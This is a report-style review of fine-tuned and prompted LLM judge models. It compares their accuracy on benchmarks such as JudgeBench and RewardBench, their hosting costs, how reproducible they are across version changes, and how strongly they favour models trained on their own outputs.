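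*J-Zero* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for continual updating. It trains a judge together with a model that writes questions and a model that answers them, so the judge keeps adapting to the latest answers. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, mostly from improvement on hard pairs. Because RM-Bench is a fixed test, this result shows that repeated updates did not damage the judge's general ability, but it does not show whether the judge kept pace with the model it was grading.

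### Questions the judge has not seen

Singh and colleagues also tested judges on fresh answers to two sets of questions, one from the training data and one that was new:

QuestionGen = A_unseen(J) − A_seen(J)

Both sets of answers come from the same group of models that the judge trained on. On DeepScaleR, accuracy was 2.1 to 10.2 points lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was Ministral 8B trained by SFT on strong answers, which was 0.6 points more accurate. On MMLU-Pro, every judge was 1.1 to 4.5 points less accurate on unseen questions.

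Difficulty doesn't explain the drop this time, because the base models lost only 0.3 points on average on DeepScaleR's unseen questions, while the trained judges lost 4.9. The trained judges may have memorized some of the right answers. Zhou and colleagues found that models often solve a problem before grading a solution, and grade incorrectly when their own solution is wrong. On hard problems, such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the cases where a model rejected a correct answer. A judge that had memorized the right answer would avoid them.

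Most of what the judges learned still carried over to unseen questions. The largest drop was in the 24B judge trained with both methods on strong answers, which scored 81.3% on seen questions and 71.1% on unseen ones. Its base model scored about 38% on both, so roughly three quarters of the gain remained on unseen questions.

### Answers that a program can't check

All of these tests use questions with one right answer. Two decent essays may contain no hidden mistake to find, and the standard for a good essay can change as models improve.

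Machine translation offers some evidence, because researchers have long trained models to predict human ratings of translations. *BLEURT* (2020) trained a metric on low-rated translations and tested it on high-rated ones. When the gap in quality was moderate, the version without extra pre-training did worse than BERTScore, which is not trained on ratings. The version with extra pre-training did worse than BERTScore only in the most extreme test, where it was trained on incorrect translations and graded excellent ones. Broad training before the specialised training may therefore help a grader stay accurate as answers improve.

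Later results also suggest that fine-tuned graders can keep working as the models they grade improve. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (2024) reports that fine-tuned metrics still performed well on translations by large language models. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) found that large language models were strong at ranking whole translation systems, while older metrics that use a reference translation were better at grading individual segments. These metrics grade only translations, often against a reference, so the results may not hold for judges of open-ended chat.

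### When to retrain

The shelf-life study doesn't show how long a judge stays reliable, because it compares two groups of models and doesn't track a judge over time. The groups overlap in age, since Qwen2.5 7B, a strong model, came out a month before Ministral 8B, a weak one. It makes more sense to retest a judge when a clearly stronger model arrives than to retrain it on a fixed schedule. All nine answering models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so a judge's performance could drop more across a larger jump in ability.

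Retraining is not always the best use of a limited budget. On strong answers, outdated judges trained with both SFT and DPO scored 9 to 18 points higher than up-to-date judges trained with SFT alone on the same base model. The outdated 24B judge also beat the up-to-date Ministral 8B judge with every training method.

No one appears to have independently replicated the study by Singh and colleagues, which did not include judges trained by reinforcement learning. The nearest evidence is from Wu and colleagues, whose reinforcement-trained image judge handled a new format better than their SFT judge did. They did not test it on answers from stronger models, so it is largely unknown how long the newer reasoning judges stay reliable as the models they grade improve.

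A developer can check whether a judge's scores still mean the same thing by labelling a small sample of the new model's answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a test for this:

E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0

A fitted function converts the judge's scores into predictions of whether people will accept an answer. Suppose people accept 62% of 200 answers from a new model, but the converted scores predict 70%. The average gap is −0.08. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4/√200, or 0.028. The average gap is almost three standard errors from zero, so the old conversion no longer holds. Refitting the function corrects the average without retraining the judge, but it can't restore the judge's ability to tell good answers from bad ones if the judge has lost it.

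Some developers build such checks into their systems. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system that re-tunes its judge when monitoring detects drift. The experiments ran for months, but the trigger never fired in live use, so the developers have validated the automatic re-tuning only offline.

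## How do judge models compare with prompted frontier models in accuracy and cost?

Fine-tuned judges can grade about as well as a frontier model on material close to their training data, but the best prompted models are usually much more accurate on hard questions with right answers. Open judges are much cheaper to run, often by a factor of ten or more. This saving comes from using an open model, so the same model without fine-tuning is just as cheap.

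### The GPT-4 that JudgeLM beat

The claim that a small judge could beat GPT-4 rests largely on results from PandaLM's test set of 999 pairs. In 2023 Zhu and colleagues reported that JudgeLM 33B agreed with people on 75.2% of the pairs, against 66.5% for GPT-4. They took GPT-4's score from the PandaLM paper and did not run the model themselves. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* later tested GPT-4-1106, the version from November 2023, which scored 75.8%, getting six more pairs right than JudgeLM.

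The newer version may not be the whole explanation, because other models' scores on the same test set also rose.

| Judge | Earlier score, % | Score in the later study, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.5 | 75.8 |
| PandaLM 7B | 59.3 | 69.0 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 65.1 | 68.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0 | 64.4 |

PandaLM 7B's score rose as much as GPT-4's. PandaLM 7B was presumably the same model in both tests, so the test procedure probably changed. PandaLM's developers had counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the two answers were swapped, which explains most of GPT-4's errors in their test. If Huang and colleagues graded each pair in only one order, that could explain much of the rise.

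The prompt also affects the comparison. GPT-4-1106 did better than JudgeLM 33B when told to reason first, but much worse when given graded examples. A claim that a judge model matches GPT-4 therefore means little without the GPT-4 version, the prompt and the rule for ties.

### Harder pairs with a right answer

PandaLM's test set records which answer people preferred. *JudgeBench*, from 2024, instead tests whether a judge can find the correct answer to a difficult question. Its developers built the pairs in four steps:

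1. They took questions with known answers from MMLU-Pro (exam questions), LiveBench (reasoning and maths) and LiveCodeBench (programming).
2. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program marked the answers.
3. GPT-4o-mini marked them too. The developers dropped any answer on which the two disagreed, usually a correct one in an unexpected format.
4. They paired a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same question.

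This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so style is little help in identifying the correct one. Length doesn't help either, since the correct answers average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561.

| Judge | Type | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM 7B | Fine-tuned | 13.1 |
| JudgeLM 7B | Fine-tuned | 25.1 |
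| JudgeLM 33B | Fine-tuned | 35.7 |
| Auto-J 13B | Fine-tuned | 36.6 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | Fine-tuned | 40.3 |
| Skywork Critic 8B | Fine-tuned | 53.4 |
| Skywork Critic 70B | Fine-tuned | 57.4 |
| Skywork Reward 8B | Scalar | 62.3 |
| Skywork Reward 27B | Scalar | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompted | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 64.3 |
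| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted, reasoning | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Prompted, reasoning | 80.9 |

Random guessing would score 25%, because a judge must be right in both orders of the answers. The paper uses 50% instead and concludes that every fine-tuned judge except Skywork's did far worse than chance. JudgeLM 7B actually scored at chance, and most of the others scored above it. PandaLM scored below chance because it called a tie in 479 of its 700 gradings. PandaLM and JudgeLM can read only 2,048 tokens, so the developers had to cut off the beginnings of long answers.

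The scoring rule also favors the scalar models, because the order of the responses can't affect their verdicts. Skywork Critic 8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs when the order was swapped, and all of those counted as errors. It was right in both orders on 53.4% of pairs, so its average accuracy in a single order was 53.4 + 18.9/2 = 62.9%. That is about the same as the scalar Skywork Reward 8B, which also started from Llama 3.1 8B. The scalar model's advantage therefore comes from its consistency rather than from being better at spotting mistakes.

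GPT-4o's score is probably too low for a fair comparison, because the pairs come from questions that GPT-4o sometimes got wrong. To check this, the developers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a second set of pairs. Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, and GPT-4o took the lead with 53.9%. So Skywork Critic 70B's lead of less than a point over GPT-4o on the original pairs doesn't show that it is the better judge.

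Judging these pairs seems to take much the same ability as solving the problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The two scores differ more within individual subjects. In maths, GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the problems and judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly, but in coding it solved 73.8% and judged only 59.5% correctly. A small judge that can't solve a problem is therefore at a disadvantage, and training it on other people's verdicts does little to change that.

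Later results fit this pattern. On JudgeBench in 2025, a prompted GPT-5 beat FARE 20B by more than 20 points. A judge trained to supply rewards may have outscored GPT-5 in 2026, if its reported score of 88.3 is comparable.

### Flow Judge, GLIDER and Selene Mini

Between September 2024 and January 2025, three companies each released a small judge model for businesses that wanted to check their chatbots and other AI products. All three models accept criteria that the user writes and give reasons along with a score.

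| | Flow Judge | GLIDER | Selene Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Flow AI | Patronus AI | Atla |
| Size and base model | 3.8B, Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B, Phi-3.5-mini | 8B, Llama 3.1 |
| Training data | 3,594 synthetic examples | About 107,000 synthetic examples and eight existing datasets | 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets |
| Source of the gradings | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mostly Llama 3.1 70B | Existing labels with synthetic critiques |
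| Training method | SFT | SFT, then preference training | DPO and SFT combined |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Apache 2.0 |

Flow AI's *Flow Judge* improved on Prometheus's method of creating training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote answers meant to earn a particular score, as GPT-4 had done for Prometheus. Flow AI then had GPT-4o and Claude each grade the answers and used their combined grades as labels instead of the intended scores, discarding cases where the two completely disagreed. It also lengthened the weaker answers so that length would not indicate quality.

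The next table compares Flow Judge with its untuned base model and GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's small commercial model. The first three rows give F1 scores and the others give accuracy.

| Test | Phi-3.5-mini, untuned | Flow Judge | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow AI's own pass/fail test | 0.813 | 0.955 | 0.910 |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.879 |
| RAGTruth, text from data | 0.525 | 0.341 | 0.569 |
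| HaluEval | 78.8% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Covid-QA | 68.1% | 80.7% | 85.8% |
| PubMedQA | 69.6% | 76.7% | 83.2% |

Flow Judge beat GPT-4o-mini on Flow AI's own test, where GPT-4o and Claude supplied the labels, but lost to it on all five outside tests in the table. Training raised Flow Judge's scores on three of those tests but lowered them on the two RAGTruth tasks, especially where the judge had to read structured data, which the training set did not include. Flow AI also used the outside tests to choose which version of the model to release, so even those scores may be slightly high.

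*GLIDER* (Deshpande, Ravi et al., 2024) covers 183 criteria and 685 subject areas, from finance to fashion. Its judge also lists the words that most influenced its decision. Adding these highlights to the training data raised the judge's average correlation with human scores from 0.480 to 0.534.

GLIDER's headline result is a correlation of 0.615 on FLASK, against 0.610 for GPT-4o, but the difference is smaller than GLIDER's margin of error of 0.01. Across all seven scoring measures, GPT-4o led by 0.548 to 0.534, and in pairwise comparison its average F1 was 0.843 to GLIDER's 0.776. GLIDER's results are still strong for a 3.8B model.

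GLIDER's lead over GPT-4o-mini in scoring is less secure. Deshpande and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.231 for GPT-4o-mini on the BiGGen Bench, while *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) reports 0.605. With the higher figure, GPT-4o-mini's average would rise from 0.452 to 0.505, still below GLIDER's. The advertised 91.3% agreement with people is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Three annotators judged whether 100 of GLIDER's outputs were right, which is an easier test than scoring the answers independently.

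Selene Mini averaged 0.753 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 0.735 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.653 for untuned Llama 3.1 8B. It scored higher than GPT-4o-mini on six benchmarks and lower on five. Its lead in the average comes entirely from two pairwise comparison benchmarks, RewardBench and EvalBiasBench. On the other nine, GPT-4o-mini averaged slightly higher, 0.729 to 0.726.

Selene Mini's gain over its base model looks solid on realistic tasks. Its agreement with experts rose from 66% to 72% on questions about company finances and from 64% to 74% on medical conversations. The gain did not carry over to the hard problems in JudgeBench, where Selene Mini scored below chance.

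All three judges remain available, but their makers moved on to other work. Flow AI had promised upgrades, and in January 2025 Vaahtio tested and fine-tuned Phi-4, a larger Microsoft model, for the same job (*Phi-4 as an LLM Evaluator*, 2025). But Flow AI's *Flow-Judge-v0.1* product page still presents the first version. It lists F1 scores of 0.96 for Flow Judge and 0.99 for GPT-4o, apparently on the test that GPT-4o helped to label.

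Patronus AI's judge model Glider has a non-commercial licence, according to its *glider* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. This rules out many of the companies that might want to use it. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Glider* describes the model as part of a software library of guardrails, which are filters that check text against a rule.

Atla also published a 70B version of Selene. By June 2026 its researchers were working on judges for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), people checked critiques that open-weight judges wrote about customer-support and coding agents. Grading one agent task can take a person hours, so the case for an automatic judge is stronger for agents than for single answers.

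### Did a tuned open model beat GPT-5.2?

In *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026), Together AI, which sells access to open models and fine-tuning services, tested judges on part of RewardBench 2. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 57.91% before fine-tuning and 62.63% after, compared with 61.62% for GPT-5.2.

The tuned model and GPT-5.2 effectively tied, with 186 and 183 correct answers on 297 test examples. Even if they disagreed on only three examples, the fewest possible, and the tuned model was right on all three, two equally good judges would produce a split that lopsided a quarter of the time (2 × (½)³ = 0.25). They much more likely disagreed on more examples, which would make the evidence for a difference weaker.

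Other results from the same test also weaken the case for tuning. Qwen3 235B, a larger open model, scored 62.63% without tuning and 61.28% after it. GPT-5.2 lost more points through ties, which Together AI recorded when swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict.

| Untuned judge | Right | Wrong | Tie | Right when it decided, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 186 | 63 | 48 | 74.7 |
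| GPT-5.2 | 183 | 43 | 71 | 81.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 172 | 57 | 68 | 75.1 |

If each tie earned half a point, GPT-5.2 would lead Qwen3 by 73.6% to 70.7%. GPT-5.2 was the better judge for users who can have a person settle ties.

The training was also unusual because the models were trained to write good answers, not to grade them. Together AI made 5,407 pairs of answers from 1,498 questions and used DPO to make the better answer in each pair more likely. Together AI expected this to make the models favour better answers when judging too. That may have worked for GPT-OSS, whose score rose by 14 examples, but it did not work for Qwen3.

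The untuned judges' scores on the "Focus" category suggest a problem with the test. They averaged 10%, while picking at random in both orders would have earned 25%. Together AI says focus is subjective, but subjectivity alone should not push scores below chance. The judges may have been following criteria that conflicted with the labels.

### What a thousand judgments cost

Companies that host models charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. For a thousand judgments, the cost in dollars is:

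cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000

The table assumes that each judgment takes 1,500 tokens for the question, answers and instructions. It gives the cost with a 200-token critique and with 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Prices are per million tokens. The first three rows use the prices in Together AI's report, and the last uses those in Featherless' *Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B* (2025), assuming they are also per million tokens.

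| Judge | Input price | Output price | Short critique | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14.00 | $5.43 | $16.63 |
| Qwen3 235B | $0.20 | $0.60 | $0.42 | $0.90 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.35 | $0.83 |
| Selene Mini 8B | $0.20 | $0.32 | $0.36 | $0.62 |

Grading every pair in both orders doubles these figures. GPT-5.2 costs about 16 times as much as GPT-OSS 120B with a short critique and 20 times as much with long reasoning. Selene Mini has about a fifteenth of GPT-OSS 120B's parameters but costs slightly more with a short critique, so a model's size is a poor guide to its hosted price. Together AI's prices come from its general list, and a host may charge more to run a customer's privately tuned copy of a model.

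Running a small judge on one's own hardware can be even cheaper. Flow AI graded about 10,000 HaluEval questions in under 22 minutes on one gaming graphics card. If such a card rents for $0.50 an hour, grading costs about two cents per thousand questions.

Judging with frontier models has also become cheaper. In 2023, GPT-4's gradings for JudgeLM cost about $40 per thousand questions, or $20 per thousand gradings if that sum covers both gradings of each question. GPT-5.2 with a short critique costs roughly a quarter as much per grading if the sum covers both, or an eighth if it doesn't, so saving money is a much weaker reason to train a judge than it was then.

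### Sending only the doubtful cases to GPT-4

A developer can use both kinds of judge. In Huang and colleagues' CascadedEval method, a fine-tuned judge grades every item, and GPT-4 regrades the items the fine-tuned judge is least confident about.

They measure confidence by entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability out:

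H = −Σ p × log p

If a judge gives two possible verdicts probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy H is 0.20, and if it gives them 0.6 and 0.4, H is 0.67. Huang and colleagues average H over all the tokens the judge writes, then subtract the same average for the base model. The difference is meant to show how much certainty came from judge training, and so whether the item resembles the training data.

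The table gives accuracy when GPT-4-1106 regrades the less confident half.

| Judge | SALAD-Bench | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B alone | 82.8 | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 69.7 |
| JudgeLM 7B and GPT-4 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 77.5 |
| Auto-J 13B alone | 72.8 | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 69.1 |
| Auto-J 13B and GPT-4 | 93.9 | 81.1 | 76.3 | 57.7 | 77.2 |
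| GPT-4 alone | 98.8 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 78.9 |

Huang and colleagues describe combining a fine-tuned judge with GPT-4 as on par with GPT-4 alone at half the API cost. The combination averages 1.4 to 1.7 points lower than GPT-4 alone, though it scores higher in three of the eight cases. Sending a random half of the examples to GPT-4 would be expected to give JudgeLM an average of 74.3, so choosing them by confidence adds about three points.

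Subtracting the base model's entropy made little difference. On the half of each test where JudgeLM's confidence was highest, its accuracy averaged 79.6% with plain entropy and 79.1% with the subtraction. Auto-J averaged 73.6% and 74.0%, respectively. A developer could therefore save computation by not running the base model.

At the prices above, grading every output with an open judge at $0.35 per thousand and sending half to GPT-5.2 would cost $3.06 per thousand, 44% less than using GPT-5.2 alone. Sending only a fifth would cost $1.43. Huang and colleagues tested the method only with judges from 2023. Reasoning judges often put nearly all their token probability on one verdict, so disagreement between several sampled gradings may be a better measure of their uncertainty.

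### When training a judge pays

If the alternative is a frontier model, training pays once the savings cover its fixed cost:

break-even number of judgments = fixed cost / saving per judgment

Suppose labels and staff time cost $10,000, and the tuned judge costs $0.35 per thousand judgments instead of GPT-5.2's $5.43. The tuned judge saves $5.08 per thousand, so the project breaks even after about two million judgments. A company that checks every message its chatbot sends could reach that quickly, but a research group that grades a few thousand answers a month would need decades. Computing for training adds little to the total. At $3 per GPU-hour, GLIDER's training run of about 40 GPU-hours would cost roughly $120, and Selene Mini's 128 GPU-hours would cost roughly $380.

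But fine-tuning saves much less money if an untuned open model is good enough. In Together AI's test, untuned Qwen3 235B matched the tuned GPT-OSS 120B, and it would cost only seven cents more per thousand judgments. At that saving, a $10,000 fine-tuning project would need more than 130 million judgments to break even, so the main reason to fine-tune would be better accuracy.

Fine-tuning a judge is most likely to improve accuracy when the base model is small, the task is narrow and stable, and the developer has reliable labels for it. Even then, it makes sense to first try a better prompt or let the model reason. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3 models of 0.6B to 4B parameters with and without thinking, and found that thinking made them better judges. For finding subtle mistakes in hard maths or code, a stronger model is usually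 a better choice than more judge training.

Deciding between two judges also takes more test data than vendors tend to use. If two judges disagree on a fifth of items, a test of 297 items can reliably detect only differences of about five points or more. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 7,700 items.

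## Are open judge models more reproducible and independent?

A judge with open weights is easier to keep unchanged and run privately than one that a company serves over the internet. Its independence is more doubtful, because most early judge models learned to copy GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A general open-weight model with a good prompt offers the same stability and privacy, so these advantages no longer justify training a specialised judge.

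### The case that developers made in 2023

Kim and colleagues gave three reasons for building Prometheus instead of relying on GPT-4. The first was that OpenAI does not disclose how GPT-4 works, so other researchers can't study or improve its grading, and a for-profit company controls what should be neutral evaluation. The second was that OpenAI can change the model at any time, which makes earlier results hard to repeat. The third was cost, which is a weaker reason now.

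Wang and colleagues, who developed PandaLM, warned that grading through an API, a service that runs the model on the provider's computers, could leak the user's data. They also complained that providers publish no clear record of changes to their models. Zhu and colleagues raised both concerns in support of JudgeLM.

The privacy argument depends on where the judge runs. A hospital that grades summaries of patient records on its own machines doesn't send them to anyone else, but it loses this protection if it rents the same open model from a hosting company. Renting is common. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), who present a library for running judges in *JudgeArena*, ran most of their own open-weight judges through OpenRouter, which passes requests to hosting companies.

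Open weights also allow research that an API does not. Vasava and Jiang could trace an error through the layers of Themis only because they had its weights. But weights don't show what data a judge was trained on, so checking that data for bad labels requires access to it as well.

### When a judge changes or disappears

Kim and colleagues drew their point about versions from *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023). That paper studies Perspective, an API that scores text for toxicity and that its owner often retrains. When Pozzobon and colleagues used a recent version to rescore the models in HELM, a public benchmark, the ranking of widely used models changed. Perspective is a classifier, but a prompted judge behind an API can change in the same way.

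*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how scores change when users move to a new version of a judge. Twelve judges, including five pairs of older and newer models, graded 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Average scores fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and rose by 125 between Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite. The smallest change, between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, was 19 points. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups could mistake the 133-point drop for a decline in students' writing.

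These were new models with new names, so a user could avoid the change by staying with the old model, but only while the provider kept it running. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable between the Portuguese and English parts of the study, so it has no English results. Sunkavalli also had every judge regrade 12 fixed essays at three points to catch silent changes, and found none in the models used for the version comparisons. The checks covered only the period of data collection, so they provide little evidence about changes over months or years.

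Withdrawals are easier to document. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, introduced a specialised grader called GPT-judge, a 6.7B GPT-3 model fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. Users never had its weights, so they could not keep running it after OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models. *TruthFlow* (2025), a method for making models more truthful, therefore used a prompted GPT-4 instead, and its scores come from a different grader than earlier *TruthfulQA* scores.

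Several popular benchmarks now have the same problem. The table lists their original judges, as reported by Lushtaku and colleagues, and the shutdown dates from OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* and current schedule.

| Benchmark | Original default judge | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4-1106-preview | 23 October 2026 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | GPT-4-1106-preview | 23 October 2026 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 |
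| m-Arena-Hard v0.1 (23 languages) | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 14 January 2027 |

After these dates, nobody can use the ordinary API to grade a new model with the same judge and compare it with the old results. Huang and colleagues compared the early judge models with GPT-4-1106, so other researchers can't easily rerun that comparison either. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but its schedule shows only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Fine-tuned versions shut down with the model they came from, as happened to GPT-judge.

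### What fixed weights do not fix

Anyone who has downloaded an open judge can keep using it, but upgrading it carries the same risk as upgrading a proprietary one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had open models score machine learning research proposals. They identified each model by a code for its exact weights, then compared the top 30% of proposals under the old and new versions.

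| Old and new judge | Change in the top 30% |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B to 3.6 27B | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B to 3.2 24B | 59% |

Some of this turnover is probably random, because the judges sampled their answers. The new Mistral version failed more seriously, giving 93% of the proposals the same score even though it wrote a different explanation for each. Its top 30% was therefore largely arbitrary. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread, but the scores still varied at least 42% less than the old version's.

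Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge with about 200 gradings before relying on it. If only the average score has changed, the user can convert old scores to the new scale. If the ranking of the items has changed, the old items need regrading. If the new judge gives most items the same score, it is unusable with that prompt. With open weights, the user can also go back to the old judge.

Even a judge that never changes can score the same text differently on different runs. One cause is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. In Sunkavalli's study, a temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38–100% of the variation between repeated gradings, depending on the judge. Setting it to zero made one judge fully repeatable, but others still varied. Average scores moved by no more than 9 points out of 1,000, so randomness matters more when grading a single essay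 than when comparing large groups.

Software and hardware can also change a verdict. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change a token's probability. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model writes and everything that follows. Lushtaku and colleagues record the software versions, settings and data for each run, but they warn that some calculations on graphics processors still cannot be repeated exactly. They also advise against comparing scores from different versions of their library.

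Measured accuracy also depends on the test procedure. For PandaLM 7B on its own test set, its developers report 59%, Huang and colleagues report 69%, and *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) reports 62%. Reproducing a result therefore requires the exact prompt, the rule for ties and the software settings as well as the model.

### Do judges favour models that learned from them?

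A judge can favour a company's models even if the company never interferes. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges prefer models trained on the judges' own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned three copies of a small base model, one on each set of answers. The three large models judged these fine-tuned models against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

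For students i and j, each trained by a different teacher, the preference leakage score is:

PLS = ½ × [(Wᵢ − Aᵢ) / Aᵢ + (Wⱼ − Aⱼ) / Aⱼ]

In one AlpacaEval comparison, GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge but only 36.8% with Gemini. Its average across the two judges was 45.95%, so its win rate with its own teacher was 19.9% higher than its average. Gemini's student won 63.2% with Gemini as the judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, so its win rate with its own teacher was 16.9% higher than its average. The mean of these two increases is 18.4%.

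The next table gives the score averaged over the two benchmarks, including later tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students, % | Qwen2.5 14B students, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5 | 0.9 |

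The score measures how far two judges disagree, so it can't show which of them is biased. A score near zero could mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that both have the same preferences. To distinguish between these possibilities, Li and colleagues had three people compare answers to 100 questions. Compared with these people's judgments, Gemini showed the most bias and Llama the least.

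The bias also passed through an intermediate model. When a student trained by GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training answers for a new student, the score was still 19–22%. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the teacher's series, such as GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4o. Training students by DPO on the teacher's choices between answers, instead of on the teacher's own answers, gave a score of only 5.2%.

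Style seems to explain much of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were poor at recognising their students' writing, so they don't appear to favour it knowingly. In a separate test against human labels, telling GPT-4 to be impartial did not reduce its bias, but correcting its verdicts with a held-out set of examples cut the bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

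There is less evidence from real leaderboards. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT models' answers, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. Three models are too few to rule out other explanations for the difference.

### Do open judges inherit their teacher's preferences?

Li and colleagues count a judge trained on another model's outputs as related to that model, but they did not test one. It is therefore unknown how strongly PandaLM, JudgeLM or Prometheus favours models trained on GPT outputs. At least the largest JudgeLM is likely to have some bias, because it agrees with GPT-4 about 90% of the time and so probably shares many of its preferences. JudgeLM also started from Vicuna, so it had learned from GPT models before its judge training.

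A direct test would have JudgeLM and human graders compare models trained on GPT-4's outputs with models trained on other models' outputs. Until someone runs this test, a judge trained on GPT-4's labels is a poor choice for checking whether GPT-4 grades fairly. Users control when such a judge changes, but it applies a standard learned from GPT-4.

Open judges can also depend on providers' terms. OpenAI prohibits using its outputs to build competitors, which restricts the use of JudgeLM's data. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) report that the 7B JudgeLM has a non-commercial licence. Flow Judge has a permissive Apache licence even though it was trained on gradings by GPT-4o and Claude. A judge's licence covers what its developer allows, so a company should also check the terms on the training data.

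Later projects avoided proprietary labels by using human judgments (FLAMe), open models (Self-Taught Evaluators and Salesforce's judges) or verdicts that a program could check (J1). An open teacher removes the dependence on a proprietary one, but it has its own biases. Self-Taught Evaluators limits this problem because Mixtral writes both answers in each pair, so the judge can't learn from the verdicts to prefer Mixtral's style to another model's. Some newer projects, such as R-Align, use proprietary teachers again.

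### An open model with a good prompt

In 2023 Wang and colleagues argued that general open models were hard to use directly as judges, because nobody had designed them for grading. Kim and colleagues found that even a 70B open model could not follow custom rubrics as well as proprietary models. Both objections were reasonable at the time, but open models have since improved greatly.

Salinas and colleagues searched 4,480 combinations of model, prompt, temperature and answer order for good judges. They used open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, without fine-tuning. The table compares their best judges at three sizes with fine-tuned judges, showing how well each agrees with people on chatbot conversations from LMSys and on PandaLM's own test set.

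| Judge | LMSys, % | PandaLM's test, % |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 42 | 60 |
| PandaLM 7B | 38 | 62 |
| PandaLM 70B | – | 67 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 42 | – |
| Prompted, under 10B | 45 | 67 |
| Prompted, up to 32B | 47 | 78 |
| Prompted, up to 72B | 49 | 76 |

The smallest prompted judge matched PandaLM 70B on PandaLM's own test, and the larger two beat it easily. Salinas and colleagues chose the prompted judges using LMSys data, so they did not tune them to PandaLM's test. On LMSys, neither fine-tuned judge did better than picking the longer answer. The best prompts asked for two scores from 0 to 10, and asking for an explanation first usually worsened performance.

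Lushtaku and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. Gemma 4 31B, the cheapest judge they tested, had a kappa of 0.17 with human votes on English questions from LMArena, the same as the proprietary Gemini 3.1 Flash. Skywork Critic 70B, a fine-tuned judge from 2024, had a kappa of 0.08. All of these values are low, but people's preferences on these questions vary widely, and the researchers' own kappa was only 0.2 when they labelled 200 examples themselves.

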